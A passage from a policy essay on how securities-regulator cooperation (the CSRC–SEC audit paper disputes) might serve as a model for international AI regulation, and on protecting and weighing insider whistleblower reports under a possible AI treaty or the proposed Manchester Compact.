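China's securities regulator, the CSRC, signed the original memorandum in 2007. Its best-documented disputes with the United States concern audit working papers, the notes that accountants keep while checking a company's books. The original memorandum doesn't list these among the records that regulators must obtain. A stronger version from 2017 does, along with telephone and internet records, according to *IOSCO EMMOU* by Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC. The CSRC doesn't seem to have signed that version.

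When the SEC demanded papers from the Chinese branch of the accounting firm Deloitte, the firm refused, citing Chinese secrecy law. The SEC then asked the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) for them. This seems to have worked, according to National Law Review, but it took almost a year, until July 2013.

The SEC also brought a case against Deloitte and four other Chinese accounting firms. The *Division of Enforcement's Post-Hearing Brief* argued that the firms had to follow American rules because they had chosen to work in American markets. The firms replied that they could be punished under Chinese law for handing over the papers. The brief also argued that more requests to the CSRC would have been futile, though the SEC's lawyers wrote it to win the case. Four of the firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each.

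A model developer could end up in the same position as those firms. The AI Office could demand test logs stored in Hangzhou, which China's Data Security Law forbids the company to send without official approval. If regulators have agreed to exchange such documents, the company can obey both laws by giving the logs to its own regulator, but otherwise it has to break one of them.

American audit inspectors had a separate agreement with the CSRC from May 2013. In 2020 they complained that they had received no documents since 2015, according to Caixin Global's *US Financial Regulators Release Report Detailing Dispute With Chinese Counterparts* (2020). The CSRC's chairman, Yi Huiman, had said that China had provided papers on 14 companies, three of them in 2019. Both statements could be true, because Yi was counting papers sent to the SEC as well as to the inspectors, though Caixin Global calls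 them contradictory.

Yi generally held, in Caixin Global's *China Was Never an Obstacle to US Getting Audit Working Papers* (2020), that exchanges had to go through regulators and respect confidentiality rules. Those rules could stop an inspection. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* describes a trial inspection that American officials had to abandon because China withheld or blacked out papers that might contain state secrets.

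China became more cooperative after Congress threatened its companies' access to the American stock market. A December 2020 law required the SEC to ban trading in a foreign company's shares if American inspectors couldn't examine its auditor for three years in a row. In 2022 the two sides agreed on access, and that December the American inspectors said they had complete access for the first time. That threat probably did more than the earlier memorandum had.

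### Whether the model would work for AI

Securities regulators in most countries enforce similar laws against similar frauds, but AI has few regulators, and some of the most expert bodies have no legal powers. The British AI Security Institute would fail IOSCO's entry check because it can't force anyone to hand over documents. The United States has no federal AI regulator that could sign an agreement like IOSCO's. The EU's AI Office could make a start, since Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that keeps it confidential.

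Governments would also use the exception for essential national interest far more often. They rarely care much about one company's trading records, but they may regard the capabilities of their best models as military secrets.

The insider also needs protection from the exchange itself. The memorandum's terms don't mention informants. Suppose Lin writes to the AI Office, and the Office passes her test logs to a Chinese ministry so that it can stop the release. The ministry might stop it, but it might also work out who sent the logs. An AI version of the memorandum should therefore bar regulators from sending a report to the informant's own government without her consent. That rule would sometimes delay a warning, but without it people like Lin would have good reason not to report at all.

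No government seems to have proposed an AI version of the memorandum, but it is the most promising of these ideas for people in democracies with working regulators, because the insider would have to do the least.

### Insiders as a check on an AI treaty

If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Whistleblowing, like satellite imagery, doesn't require the suspected country's permission.

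In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three use features of AI chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. The researchers warn that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or needs testing. Insider reports need no new hardware, so governments could start using them sooner and more cheaply than the hardware-based approaches.

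Much of the burden falls on the insider, who may have to leave her country for good. A treaty would have to offer her asylum and money to live on. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him in Rome.

The evidence from arms control is mixed on how reliably insiders expose violations. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes involved, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, which allowed Western governments to confront Moscow. But by then the programme had run for about 15 years and employed tens of thousands of people. An AI project would have fewer potential informants because it would need far fewer people,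 and the number may keep falling as AI does more of the research.

Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called "Curveball" falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for invading the country in 2003.

When cheating is rare, even a low rate of false reports can make most reports false. Suppose 1% of labs break the agreement in a given year, insiders report half of those breaches, and 1% of honest labs are falsely reported. Out of 10,000 labs, 100 would be cheating and 50 of them would be reported, along with 99 of the 9,900 honest labs. Only about a third of the reports would be true. An insider report would therefore be a good reason to inspect a lab but not to punish a country.

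If a report can trigger an inspection, a government could plant a false one to get its experts inside a rival's lab. The treaty banning chemical weapons has two safeguards that an AI agreement could copy. Its executive council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request abusive, and the inspected country can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation. Protecting secrets would be harder at an AI lab, because the evidence of a breach might be the same training code that a competitor wants to steal.

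Governments will also suspect the reporting channel itself. To Chinese officials, a foreign inbox that invites Chinese engineers to describe secret projects would look much like spy recruitment, and American officials would think the same of a Chinese one. An international body with staff from both countries would arouse less suspicion, but insiders might fear that one of its staff would report them to their own government. Nobody seems to have a good solution to this problem, which is probably the main reason to treat insider reports as a supplement to technical checks.

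### The Manchester Compact and the network of institutes

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the Manchester Compact, which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure is the closest to insider reports, but it seems to be about what companies and governments disclose. The government hasn't yet published a draft, so there is still time to add a provision for employees.

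The Compact couldn't receive reports unless its members created a body to do so. The G20 has no permanent staff, and its presidency moves to another country each year. More realistically, each member could name one authority that accepts reports from abroad, promise not to punish people who use it, and pass on reports that concern another member. The G20 set a precedent in 2019 by adopting principles on protecting whistleblowers, which are voluntary and mainly about corruption.

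The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could remove any clause on insiders. China would have an obvious objection to a promise that conflicts with its secrecy laws, and the current American government has shown little enthusiasm for foreign regulation of its companies.

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, so they could assess an insider's technical report better than almost anyone. But the network has no channel for receiving insiders' reports and no power over companies, and China is not a member.

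The network's members could help an insider even without a treaty. If Priya sent her test questions to the institute in Singapore, it could ask its partners to try them on the published model. The AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, could use the results to open its own case.
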